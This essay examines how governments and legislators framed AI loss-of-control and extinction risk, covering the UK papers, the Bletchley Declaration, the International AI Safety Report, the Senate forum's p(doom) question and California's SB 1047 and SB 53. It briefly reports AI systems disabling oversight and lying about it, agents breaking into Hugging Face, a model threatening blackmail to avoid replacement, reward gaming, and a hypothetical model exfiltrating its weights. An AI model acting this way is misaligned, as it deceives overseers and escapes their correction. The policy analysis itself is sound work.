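Officials sorted the risks in the discussion paper under three headings, in this order: societal harms, such as biased decisions and lost jobs; misuse; and loss of control. Loss of control can happen in two ways. People may hand more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheaper or work better, until it becomes very hard to take the decisions back. Or AI systems may seek influence at people's expense. The second would require a system with both a disposition to reduce human control and the ability to do so when people try to stop it.

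The second possibility restates the forums' argument in official language. The paper calls preventing misalignment "an unsolved technical research problem" and describes instrumental convergence without naming it, saying that reducing human control would advance "many possible unintended goals". *UK government publishes frontier AI capabilities and risks*, a LessWrong post written before its author had finished reading the paper, said it looked like "a pretty good primer on AI risk".

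But officials qualified the argument at nearly every step. According to the paper, many experts think loss of control is very unlikely, while many others fear it could be "permanent and catastrophic". The section ends by calling it "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". A minister could learn from this that experts disagreed, but not whether the worried ones put the chance at one in three or one in a thousand.

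The discussion paper also uses "misaligned" more broadly than people on the forums do. It applies the word to recommendation algorithms that promote extremist content and medical algorithms that misdiagnose patients, and calls discrimination caused by a biased model "a kind of alignment problem". This gave people worried about discrimination and people worried about extinction a shared term, but it could also make misalignment sound like an ordinary defect. The glossary illustrates "misgeneralisation" with a system that has mostly seen pictures of white cats and labels a black one a dog. That system fails at its task, whereas people on the forums worry about systems that pursue the wrong goal very capably.

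The later *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a better example. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It could still find its way around, but it had learned the wrong goal.

The discussion paper's section on loss of control does not contain the words "existential" or "extinction". The word "existential" appears in the UK government's Annex A, where the Government Office for Science wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI that was misaligned or inadequately controlled, though many experts considered the risk very unlikely. A cautious official could accept this wording because it commits the government to almost nothing, and it applies equally to many dangers that no government spends money on. The annex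 does explain what would have to go wrong. A system would need to gain control over something important, such as weapons or finance, and prevent people from correcting it or switching it off. The annex also lists eight likely categories of future risk, the sixth of which is loss of human control.

Both documents carried a notice that they were not government policy. The introduction to the discussion paper describes a loss of trust in AI as an "overarching risk" that would "permanently deny us and future generations" its benefits. The forums' definition of x-risk includes a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Officials used very similar language to warn that people might not trust AI enough to use it.

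### What 28 countries signed

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) needed the agreement of 28 countries and the European Union, and both the United States and China signed it. It begins with the benefits of AI and lists human rights, fairness, bias and privacy among the matters that need attention before it turns to the "frontier". Its definition of that term is close to the British one but also covers some narrower systems with harmful capabilities, such as AI models for bioengineering.

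The word "alignment" appears once, where the signatories say that substantial risks may come from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". A regular reader of LessWrong would take this to mean a superintelligence pursuing its own goals, while a diplomat might think of a chatbot that ignores its instructions. The wording covers both, so people with very different beliefs could sign it. European lawmakers later reused the phrase in the EU AI Act.

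The declaration does not contain the words "existential" or "extinction", or the phrase "loss of control". Its strongest warning is of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The signatories don't say how much harm would be catastrophic, and because they have just singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, most readers will probably think of cyberattacks and pathogens.

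The claim changed along with the wording. If researchers proved that people will always be able to switch off a superintelligence, the advocates' main argument that AI could cause extinction would fail, but every sentence of the declaration could still be true, because criminals could still misuse the most capable models. The remedies were also modest. Governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, which they recognised might differ. They said frontier AI companies had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety but required nothing specific of them.

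The organisers did use the missing phrase, "loss of control", in the title of a discussion session. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) lists a first-day session called "Risks from Loss of Control over Frontier AI". Delegates could discuss the risk without having to agree that it was real.

### Loss of control in the International AI Safety Report

The summit also led to a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI under Yoshua Bengio, who signed the extinction statement. This grew into the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition came out in February 2026. More than 100 experts guided the work, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. In this edition, loss of control means that at least one general-purpose AI system is operating "outside of anyone's control" and that regaining control would be "either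 extremely costly or impossible".

The definition depends on whether people can recover control, and does not mention deaths. It would cover a system that escaped permanently and did little damage, but not one that killed thousands of people before engineers easily shut it down. The paper *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) treats the definition as limited to catastrophic or existential risks, but acknowledges in a footnote that a permanent loss of control would not always lead to catastrophe.

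Bengio's team also narrowed the subject. The British discussion paper had covered both gradual dependence on AI and systems that seize influence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls gradual dependence "passive" loss of control and discusses it partly in a separate section on human autonomy, so its loss-of-control section can concentrate on systems that actively undermine oversight. That section is one of eight on particular risks. The report classes loss of control as a malfunction, the same category it uses for software that gives wrong answers.

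Some experts, according to the report, "give credence to outcomes as severe as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity". The countries at Bletchley had left out the word "extinction". Other experts find such outcomes implausible, because they expect either that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report gives no probability, but traces the disagreement to three questions: what AI systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against human control, and whether people will deploy the systems in settings that give them the opportunity to do so.

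Policymakers can act on these questions. Even an official who can't judge a P(doom) of 20 per cent can ask what access a system has to power grids or bank accounts, and whether it needs that access. The questions also let readers check the evidence piece by piece. In laboratory tests, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. But AI agents still consistently failed at longer tasks and could not complete some of the steps needed to copy themselves, such as passing identity checks to rent computing power. The report concluded that current systems were not capable enough to cause loss of control.

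However, leaving out the numbers hides disagreement, as it did in the extinction statement, because experts who want governments to do very different things can agree that the risk merits attention. A range of their guesses would have shown how far apart they were, though an average would not have.

The report used evidence published before December 2025. In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Lieu later described this incident to support his bill. In September, the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a brief on the incident. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had the wrong goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it to. He said all three conditions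 had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

The panel defined loss of control more broadly than Bengio's earlier report, as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system", even if only temporarily. The Hugging Face breach was stopped, so it hardly fits the earlier definition, but it may fit the panel's. A legislator who hears that experts have warned of loss of control should therefore ask which definition they are using. The panel did not predict a severe case, but it refused to treat uncertainty as a sign that people would stay in control.

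### How officials spoke about losing control

Security officials also took up the idea. In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, included AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control" among potential future threats. The House of Lords Library quotes him as saying, "Given the risk of hype and scaremongering, I will choose my words carefully." He said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios" and called himself, on the whole, a tech optimist. McCallum evidently expected the subject to sound like science fiction even without the forums' jargon.

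In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* reported that people in AI policy often regarded loss of control as speculative and "closer to science fiction scenarios". The phrase "loss of control" had not freed the idea from the reputation that "superintelligence" had given it, but it had acquired a regular place in official work. For example, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has a section on assessing the risk, alongside sections on testing systems and predicting their effects on society.

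By then, Bengio's language was less guarded than that of the reports he had led. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, from September 2026, he said that AI agents had done things that "would be crimes if committed by a human". The summary on his website describes the subject as "the unprecedented threat posed by uncontrolled frontier AI", which combines Britain's phrases "frontier AI" and "loss of control".

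### Does "frontier" flatter the companies?

Critics can fairly object that "frontier" is a flattering word that suggests exploration and discovery. The companies used it in the name of their own trade body. The Government Office for Science warned in the UK government's Annex A that AI companies need investors to believe in the power of their models, and that this was highly likely to influence their public statements. It also saw a risk that a few companies would have too much influence over their own regulation. Employees of such companies had helped write the paper that proposed "frontier AI" as a category.

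The term "frontier" flatters companies but also brings obligations. The same paper argued that self-regulation would probably not be enough and that governments might need to license frontier models. A company that advertises its model as the world's most capable will also struggle to persuade a regulator that rules for the most capable models don't apply to it.

A more serious objection is that the word directs attention to future harms and away from present ones. Someone refused a loan by biased software gets no help from rules for the newest models if the bank uses an older one. The summit's organisers explicitly excluded less advanced foundation models and low-risk narrow systems. Anderljung and colleagues had anticipated the objection, writing that frontier regulation should be only one part of a broader set of policies and that governments should urgently address the risks from current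 systems. According to the annex, work on today's harms would also help prepare for some future ones, and neglecting clear near-term risks for the sake of unpredictable ones would be "inefficient".

This answers the charge that frontier rules must displace others, but officials and scientists have limited time, and their focus did narrow somewhat afterwards. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks "at the frontier of AI capabilities" and says it is meant to complement assessments of the broader concerns, including the UN panel's. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI then devoted its first thematic brief to the breach at Hugging Face. Critics could reasonably cite this as the pattern they had feared, though the panel could reply that the breach was also a present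 harm, since it had already happened.

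## Personal odds of doom at the Senate forum of December 2023

The Bletchley Declaration warned of catastrophic harm without saying how likely it was. Five weeks later, on 6 December 2023, the majority leader of the US Senate asked experts at a forum for their personal odds of doom.

Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, had spent the autumn hosting private "AI Insight Forums" with three other senators: Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans, and Martin Heinrich, a Democrat. The eighth was titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", so the field's own term "alignment" appeared on a Senate agenda without being put into plainer language. The seventeen guests included Yoshua Bengio; Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley; Malo Bourgon, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded; senior staff of OpenAI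 and Anthropic; investors in AI companies; a trade union official; and people who study the harms of existing systems.

In his prepared text, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), Schumer promised a discussion in "concrete and sober terms" and asked the guests to avoid clumsy comparisons with electricity or nuclear power. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, reports that Schumer first asked each guest to give, in thirty seconds or less, a "p(doom)" and a "p(hope)" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a question that isn't in the prepared text. Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023) had a similar account from people in the room, one of whom found it "kind of surreal". Schumer confirmed that the subject had come up but wouldn't give his own figure.

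Some guests declined to answer too, and reporters learned only some of the answers. Bourgon told Miller that his estimate was in double digits, though he saw little use in an exact number. He considered the odds of a coin flip (50 per cent), two heads in a row (25 per cent) and Russian roulette (about 17 per cent) all "unacceptably high". Russell rejected the question. He called the danger "a decision problem" because the senators, unlike weather forecasters, were helping to decide what would happen.

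Several others said zero. According to Russell, they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in the matter. Miller doesn't name them, so outsiders can't check this. Money can't be the whole explanation, because the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the extinction statement in May even though their companies had a great deal at stake.

Bourgon, Bengio and Russell gave no numerical odds of doom in their written statements. *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023) called human extinction "the most likely outcome" of building smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment. *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) described catastrophe as "a distinct possibility, not a remote one", but acknowledged that nobody can be very confident about dangers that researchers haven't reproduced in a laboratory. *Written Statement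 of Stuart Russell* (2023) referred to "an unacceptable risk".

Russell and Bengio did not need to give a figure for the chance of disaster, partly because both wanted developers to prove a system safe before releasing it, as drug companies must. Under such a rule, a senator doesn't have to know the chance of disaster, because the company has to show that it is low enough. Someone still has to decide what counts as low enough, but the regulator can do that later, for one system at a time.

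Schumer's closing remarks, *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), call alignment research "key to decreasing existential risk from AI systems". The remarks were prepared beforehand, so they are poor evidence of what the guests agreed on, but his office was evidently comfortable with the terms "alignment" and "existential risk". The vocabulary had changed by 2024, when the four U.S. Senate hosts listed the eighth forum as "Safeguarding Against AI Risks" in their roadmap for AI policy.

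### The sceptics' replies

A sceptic supplied the most exact number. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs the investment firm AI Fund, saw no plausible path to extinction, but he multiplied out a scenario to show how an agency might estimate one. Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, considers the next 100 years and breaks the scenario into three steps:

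- A leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 1 in 1,000.
- Other leading systems fail to notice or stop it: less than 1 in 100.
- It gains the means to kill everyone, for example through nuclear weapons: less than 1 in 100.

Together these figures give odds of 1 in 10,000,000. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and admitted that some of his assumptions were debatable. He wanted Congress to fund agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology to properly estimate the odds of many kinds of harm.

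Critics can see which step of Ng's estimate they disagree with, which they can't do with Bourgon's "double digits". Someone who puts the three steps at 10, 50 and 20 per cent gets 1 per cent, a hundred thousand times Ng's result. The steps also depend on each other. A system able to seize nuclear weapons would probably also be good at hiding from other systems, so the second and third figures should be the odds given that the first step has already happened. Ng also estimated the odds of only one route to extinction.

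He based the first figure partly on how well AI systems already behaved. A week later, *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* (Ng, 2023) described giving GPT-4 a mock function for starting a nuclear war and asking it to cut carbon emissions. In repeated attempts, GPT-4 never used the function, and once proposed a publicity campaign instead. This is decent evidence about GPT-4, but the first figure covered a century. Ng had called obeying the law the default, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did not follow it.

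Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, complained in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) that people predict the end of humanity with "minimal or no data", and feared that they would bring about rules that stifle innovation. The complaint was fair, but Casado himself cited nothing when he told the senators that industry had solved the problem of explaining how AI models reach their conclusions. Russell and Bourgon each wrote for the same meeting that the models' inner workings remained a mystery.

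Hodan Omaar, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, replied to Schumer that her p(doom) for AGI was about the same as for other hypothetical and unproven risks, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, she compares fears of AGI to fears that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth, and objects to the phrase "God-like AI" as a way of pushing a narrative. (Schumer's opening text mentions a "digital god".) But physicists had evidence against the fear of black holes, since cosmic rays have struck the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without harm. Nobody has a comparable record for AGI. Omaar accepted that policymakers couldn't tell which experts were right, and proposed an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, to watch for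 signs of AGI.

Opposition also came from people with no AI companies to protect. In the podcast *Congressional 'AI' Hearings Say More about Lawmakers*, the linguist Bender and the sociologist Hanna (2023) criticised an "alarmist fixation" on p(doom) when privacy laws were overdue.

### Two people who both say 10 per cent

A p(doom) expresses how strongly one person believes that AI will cause a disaster. An insurer who puts the chance of a house fire at 1 in 400 can base that figure on a count of fires among similar houses, which statisticians call a reference class. There are no past cases of superintelligence from which to estimate how often it would kill its makers.

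The people who quote these figures also have not agreed on what counts as doom, or by when. Suppose Anna and Ben both say 10 per cent. Anna means the chance that AI kills everyone by 2100. She reaches 10 per cent by combining a 50 per cent chance that someone builds a superintelligence by then with a 20 per cent chance that it kills everyone if they do. Ben means the chance that people permanently lose control of a superintelligence if someone builds one, and he expects humanity to survive four out of five such losses. So Anna thinks a superintelligence, once built, has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, while Ben thinks the chance is 2 per cent.

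Schumer's question, as reporters relayed it, had the same gap. A guest could answer "zero" because they thought AGI would be harmless, or because they thought nobody would build it. The first guest has no reason to support a safety rule, but the second might accept one as a precaution with little downside. Bourgon's written claim applied only if people built smarter-than-human AI without solving alignment, so he could have given a much lower overall figure without contradicting himself.

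As Russell's objection implies, the chance of disaster also depends on what Congress does, and a listener can't tell from a number alone whether the speaker expects Congress to act.

### Official ways of stating a risk

After the meeting, Young told reporters that there were many gradations between "doomsday level" and "not doomsday level". He hoped for "a methodology for measuring the different risk levels", according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. Governments already have several methodologies for measuring risk, but they designed them for other dangers.

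Britain's National Risk Register places emergencies on a grid with five bands of likelihood and five of impact. Officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each danger and estimate the chance of it happening within five years, or within two for deliberate attacks. A p(doom) can go on the grid only if it specifies an event and a date. For example, a 10 per cent chance of extinction within ten years, with the risk spread evenly, is about 5 per cent over five years. In the 2023 edition, that is on the border of the second-highest likelihood band.

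Officials would first have to accept extinction as a *reasonable* worst case, which the experts dispute. The highest band for deaths begins at just over 1,000, so human extinction would score the same on that measure as a flood that killed that many people. The 2023 edition did not place AI on the grid and described it as a "chronic" risk, one that gradually weakens a country.

British intelligence analysts use a scale that ties phrases to ranges of probability, so that a minister and an analyst mean the same thing by "likely". The scale may work badly for catastrophic risks. It describes a probability of 10 to 20 per cent as "highly unlikely", so an analyst who saw a 15 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade would have to use that phrase, and the minister might reasonably give the risk no further attention. The analysts' separate rating of confidence would be more useful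 here, because it shows whether an estimate of 15 per cent rests on good evidence or is mostly a guess.

US agencies have to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations, and they put a money value on each death a rule is likely to prevent. For 2023 the Department of Transportation used about $13 million. With some 335 million Americans, a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies is an expected loss of roughly $440 trillion, about sixteen times the country's annual output. Ng's 1 in 10,000,000 gives roughly $440 million. The calculation can't settle which probability to use, so the choice of probability in effect determines the result.

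Official guidance offers a partial solution called break-even analysis. An agency that can't estimate a benefit may ask how large it would have to be to justify the cost. On the same assumptions, a rule costing $1 billion would break even if it cut the chance of extinction by about 1 in 4 million. Anna and Ben could both support such a rule without settling what their 10 per cents mean, but Ng could not, because his whole estimate is smaller than that. The calculation also applies the $13 million far beyond its original basis, since economists derive it from what people will pay to avoid small risks to themselves.

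Legislators can avoid percentages. California's 2025 law uses the phrase "foreseeable and material risk", and the FRONTIER Act in Congress weighs a harm's probability together with its magnitude.

### Quoting a company chief's number

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger agreed. BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans as ">10 per cent within the next decade". This is more precise than most p(doom) estimates because it specifies both an event and a date.

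Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists it alongside Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent for extinction and the 25 per cent chance that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave of things going "really, really badly". Hinton's and Amodei's figures describe different outcomes, since things could go very badly without humanity going extinct. Axios also noted that inside a laboratory, 10 per cent can be shorthand for "enormous uncertainty". Outsiders compare it with an aeroplane that has a one-in-ten chance of crashing, and may wonder why anyone who believes the figure is still developing AI. Some took Hubinger's post for marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale.

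Members of Congress were divided. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sanders was already arranging a private briefing for senators of both parties, with Hinton among the speakers. But the senior Democrat on one committee, speaking anonymously, told Solender that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually damage their credibility. The same Democrat still supported a select committee on AI, partly to spare their own staff from having to learn about it. These reactions don't show how much effect the number had, because Coxon's resignation and the word "kill" would have caused alarm without it.

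Some advocates avoid risking their own credibility by quoting someone else. *Meeting Cheat Sheet*, a 2026 guide for people who lobby legislators, tells them to lead with who is concerned, "not your own claims". Its statistics include a "10-25% chance of civilizational catastrophe", which it credits to Anthropic's chief executive. A legislator can't easily dismiss him as an outsider, and a company has little obvious to gain from calling its own product dangerous. The sheet also includes the comparison with an aeroplane.

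The sheet also tells advocates to say that experts agree there is a risk but disagree about its size (10 to 50 per cent) and timing (2 to 10 years), and that "Even the floor is 10%". This is false. Ng's figure was 1 in 10,000,000, and several of Schumer's guests said zero. A staffer who has read about the forum will know this and may doubt the rest of the sheet.

Advocates still have good reason to state a number, because a legislator deciding between a reporting rule and a ban needs to know how worried they are. They should give their own estimate and say what event it covers, by what date, and the main steps behind it. An advocate who privately believes 60 per cent but quotes Amodei's 10 to 25 per cent hides most of their worry. They also can't explain how Amodei reached his figure if a staffer asks why it isn't 2 per cent.

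## California's two safety bills

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, tried twice to turn estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe into rules that companies could follow. The California legislature passed his first bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom signed the second, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the country's first legislation on frontier AI safety and SB 1047 as a stricter version of it.

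Some of the bills' supporters feared that a misaligned AI system, one with the wrong goals, would escape its developers' control and kill a great many people. If a law forbade companies to build misaligned AI, neither a company nor a court could tell whether the company had broken it, because nobody has a reliable way to inspect a model's goals. The drafters therefore had to describe something that people can observe. They also had to decide how much harm counts, how likely it must be, which companies to regulate and what to require of them.

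### SB 1047 and "critical harm"

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million of computing power. No known model was that large when the Assembly considered the bill in June 2024. The Center for AI Safety had published the extinction statement a year earlier, and its lobbying arm was one of the bill's sponsors, the term used in Sacramento for outside groups that promote a bill. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent a "critical harm", keep the ability to shut their models down and hire independent auditors. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such a harm.

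The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), lists four kinds of critical harm:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it;
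- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The third item addresses the forums' worry about misalignment. Serious crimes usually require a state of mind, such as intent or recklessness, and a court would struggle to decide whether a model intends anything. The drafters avoided this problem by asking whether the same conduct would be a crime if a human had committed it. If enough people died, this test would apply equally to a model that had learned the wrong goal and to one that had malfunctioned.

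An earlier draft of SB 1047 counted a harm only if it would have been significantly harder to cause without the model. That condition makes sense for a chatbot that explains how to build a weapon, since the user might have found the same instructions in a library, but it makes much less sense for a machine that acts by itself. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out in *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for members, that the draft might not cover a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because its creator could just as easily have picked up a knife. The committee narrowed the exemption to information that people could get elsewhere.

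The staff analysis described the danger more bluntly than the bill did. It opens with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who warned of a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". It repeats that phrase when it calls the amended bill a strong framework for oversight, and later reproduces the extinction statement. The bill's own findings say only that AI, if not "properly subject to human controls", may have the potential "to be used to create novel threats", such as weapons of mass destruction. The findings mention human control, but "to be used" implies that the threat is people misusing AI. A legislator who read only the bill might not have guessed that some of its supporters feared extinction.

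### "Science fiction" and the veto

The state Senate had passed SB 1047 by 32 to 1, but opposition grew over the summer. KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* reports that prominent people in the AI industry, including many who had raised safety concerns themselves, were now dismissing such concerns as science fiction. Andrew Ng complained that the bill regulated "hypothetical risks of the technology rather than concrete risks of actual applications". Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". CalChamber (2024), the news service of a business group that opposed the bill, reports that Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener that she supported rules against "demonstrable risks to public safety" but that his bill fell short of this.

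Ng had a point, because the bill dealt with models that did not yet exist. But any rule meant to prevent a new kind of disaster has to deal with hypothetical risks. The committee's staff quoted a think tank's warning that regulation would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for concrete harms. Lofgren's test may also be impossible to meet before a catastrophe happens, unless laboratory experiments count as demonstrating the risk.

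Other critics criticized the bill's supporters. Fortune (2024) noted the Center for AI Safety's financial links to effective altruism (EA). Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, responded to a list of the bill's backers with "EA just doing EA things."

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the center's lobbying arm, told KQED that people could support the bill without believing in "AI-terminator-wakes-up-and-kills-everyone scenarios". They could worry instead about hackers and foreign states taking down infrastructure, or about biological weapons. He described the bill fairly, since its first two critical harms don't require a model to act against anyone's wishes. But his argument differed from the one in the extinction statement, and it didn't explain why the center had sponsored the bill. Advocates later argued among themselves about whether the bill's supporters should have said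 "extinction" outright.

In his veto message, Newsom disagreed with people who saw "no problem here to solve" and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe. He did not call the danger science fiction. He objected that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, and that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". The message may not give all his reasons, but nothing in it suggests that different vocabulary would have saved the bill.

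Newsom then asked three academics and policy experts to lead a working group on frontier models. Its final report, in June 2025, recommended more transparency and a system for reporting incidents, and Wiener added both to SB 53. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), from April, describes an earlier version of the bill, with a plan for a public computing cluster and protection for employees who report "critical risks". By July, the bill also required companies to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk".

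SB 53 did not revive SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, or the duty to be able to shut a model down. Amendments in September removed a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic, which had refused to support SB 1047 unless Wiener amended it, endorsed SB 53. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the final Assembly vote, includes a letter in which the company preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". SB 53 described much the same dangers as SB 1047 but required companies to do far less, so its success should not be credited to the phrase "catastrophic risk".

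### The definition of catastrophic risk

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from an archive of AI legislation, reproduces the law. A catastrophic risk has to be "foreseeable and material". It must be a risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident, in which the model does at least one of the following:

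- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law does not define "foreseeable" or "material", or set a probability for either. The risk would certainly be material at Malo Bourgon's double-digit estimate, but hardly at Ng's figure of 1 in 10,000,000. The company makes this judgement first, because it chooses the thresholds at which it will treat a model as potentially catastrophic. If the company breaks the law, the state's Attorney General can take it to court, where the judge would also have no set probability to apply.

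The definition covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. This matters for loss of control because a model could escape from the company's computers months before any customer sees it. The model only has to contribute materially to the harm, so a company can't avoid the definition by showing that someone else's carelessness also contributed.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for a July hearing, described a draft with a threshold of more than 100 people, which staff thought would capture "only the most dire situations". By September the threshold was 50. In the committee's later *SB 53* (2025), staff listed more than a dozen ways the bill had been narrowed to meet opponents' concerns. They didn't include the change from 100 to 50, which made the bill broader.

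Another change worked in the opposite direction. The July draft counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the law counts only harm from a single incident. Suppose a model defrauds 200,000 people of $10,000 each over a year. Under the July wording, the $2 billion total could plausibly have counted as harm from one scheme. Under the law, a company could argue that there were 200,000 separate incidents, each far below the threshold.

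In July, SB 53 listed the things a model might do in a separate definition of "dangerous capability". The September amendments moved the list into the definition of "catastrophic risk" and changed it. The earlier version included the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", but now the model has to carry out the attack with no meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang closely supervises a model throughout an attack on a power grid, the attack may fall outside the definition however many people die. The amended bill still covers rogue machines but leaves out part of the danger from hackers, which Calvin had offered as the danger people could accept without believing in rogue machines.

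The law's definition of catastrophic risk requires large-scale harm together with at least one of three other elements: the weapon, the unsupervised crime or the evasion of control. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a think tank guide, wrongly lists the 50 casualties and these three elements as four separate catastrophic risks. On that reading, a model that briefly escaped its developer's control and did no damage would count as a catastrophic risk.

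### From "misalignment" to "evading the control"

The committee's staff explained misalignment to legislators with an example from a video game. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, trained a system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The system learned to drive in circles in a harbour, hitting other boats and catching fire, because this scored more points than winning the race. Staff compared it to the enchanted broom in *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, which fetches water until it floods the workshop. They wrote that "such misalignment could prove catastrophic" as people give AI more critical work.

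In the law's findings, the legislature names "loss of control" as a possible source of catastrophe, along with biological attacks and hacking. The staff analysis explains why a system might act against its makers' wishes. The definition, which is the part with legal force, describes only the behaviour of "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", so a company's lawyers can apply it without a theory of machine goals.

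The wording covers more than people on the forums had in mind. If a bank tells an AI agent to stop trading, and the agent carries on and destroys over $1 billion of the bank's property, it has evaded its user's control, whether because of a strange goal or an ordinary bug. A fall in the bank's share price would not count, because the law excludes lost equity value. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy could still support a rule that covers this agent. But the law doesn't define "evading", so the term arguably covers both a model that ignores one instruction and one that hides on a foreign server for a year.

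### What companies must report

A developer that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must explain how the company protects its unreleased models from theft. It must also cover the dangers of using a model inside the company, including the danger that the model circumvents "oversight mechanisms". The company must send a summary of its assessments of internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

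All frontier developers, including those with less revenue, must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. Three of the four kinds of incident are a loss of control of the model that causes death or bodily injury, unauthorised access to or removal of the model's weights that results in death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy and enough computers can run the model.

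The fourth kind is deception. A company must report a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against it to subvert its controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. This is the forums' fear of a scheming AI in fairly plain English, but with two conditions. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, so a laboratory need not report a model that lies during such a test. The deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, a condition that was not in the July draft.

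Most of the evidence staff gave legislators came from tests of this kind. In one, a model learned that an engineer about to replace it was having an affair. In July staff wrote that the model "blackmailed the engineer", and in September that it "indicated an intent to blackmail" him. Either way, the company would not have had to report the result as an incident if the test was designed to elicit such behaviour.

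### A model that copies itself

Suppose a large developer uses an unreleased model to write software. One night the model copies its weights to a rented server outside the company and starts running there. Engineers find out the next morning.

The first provisions that apply require the company to keep the promises in its own framework. If the framework said that no model could move its own weights, and the company never installed the controls, it is in breach and the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But if the company did everything it had promised and the model still moved its weights, there is no breach.

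Whether the company must report the escape depends on how the model got out and who has been hurt. The table compares how the law and its two predecessors treat the copy at each of four stages.

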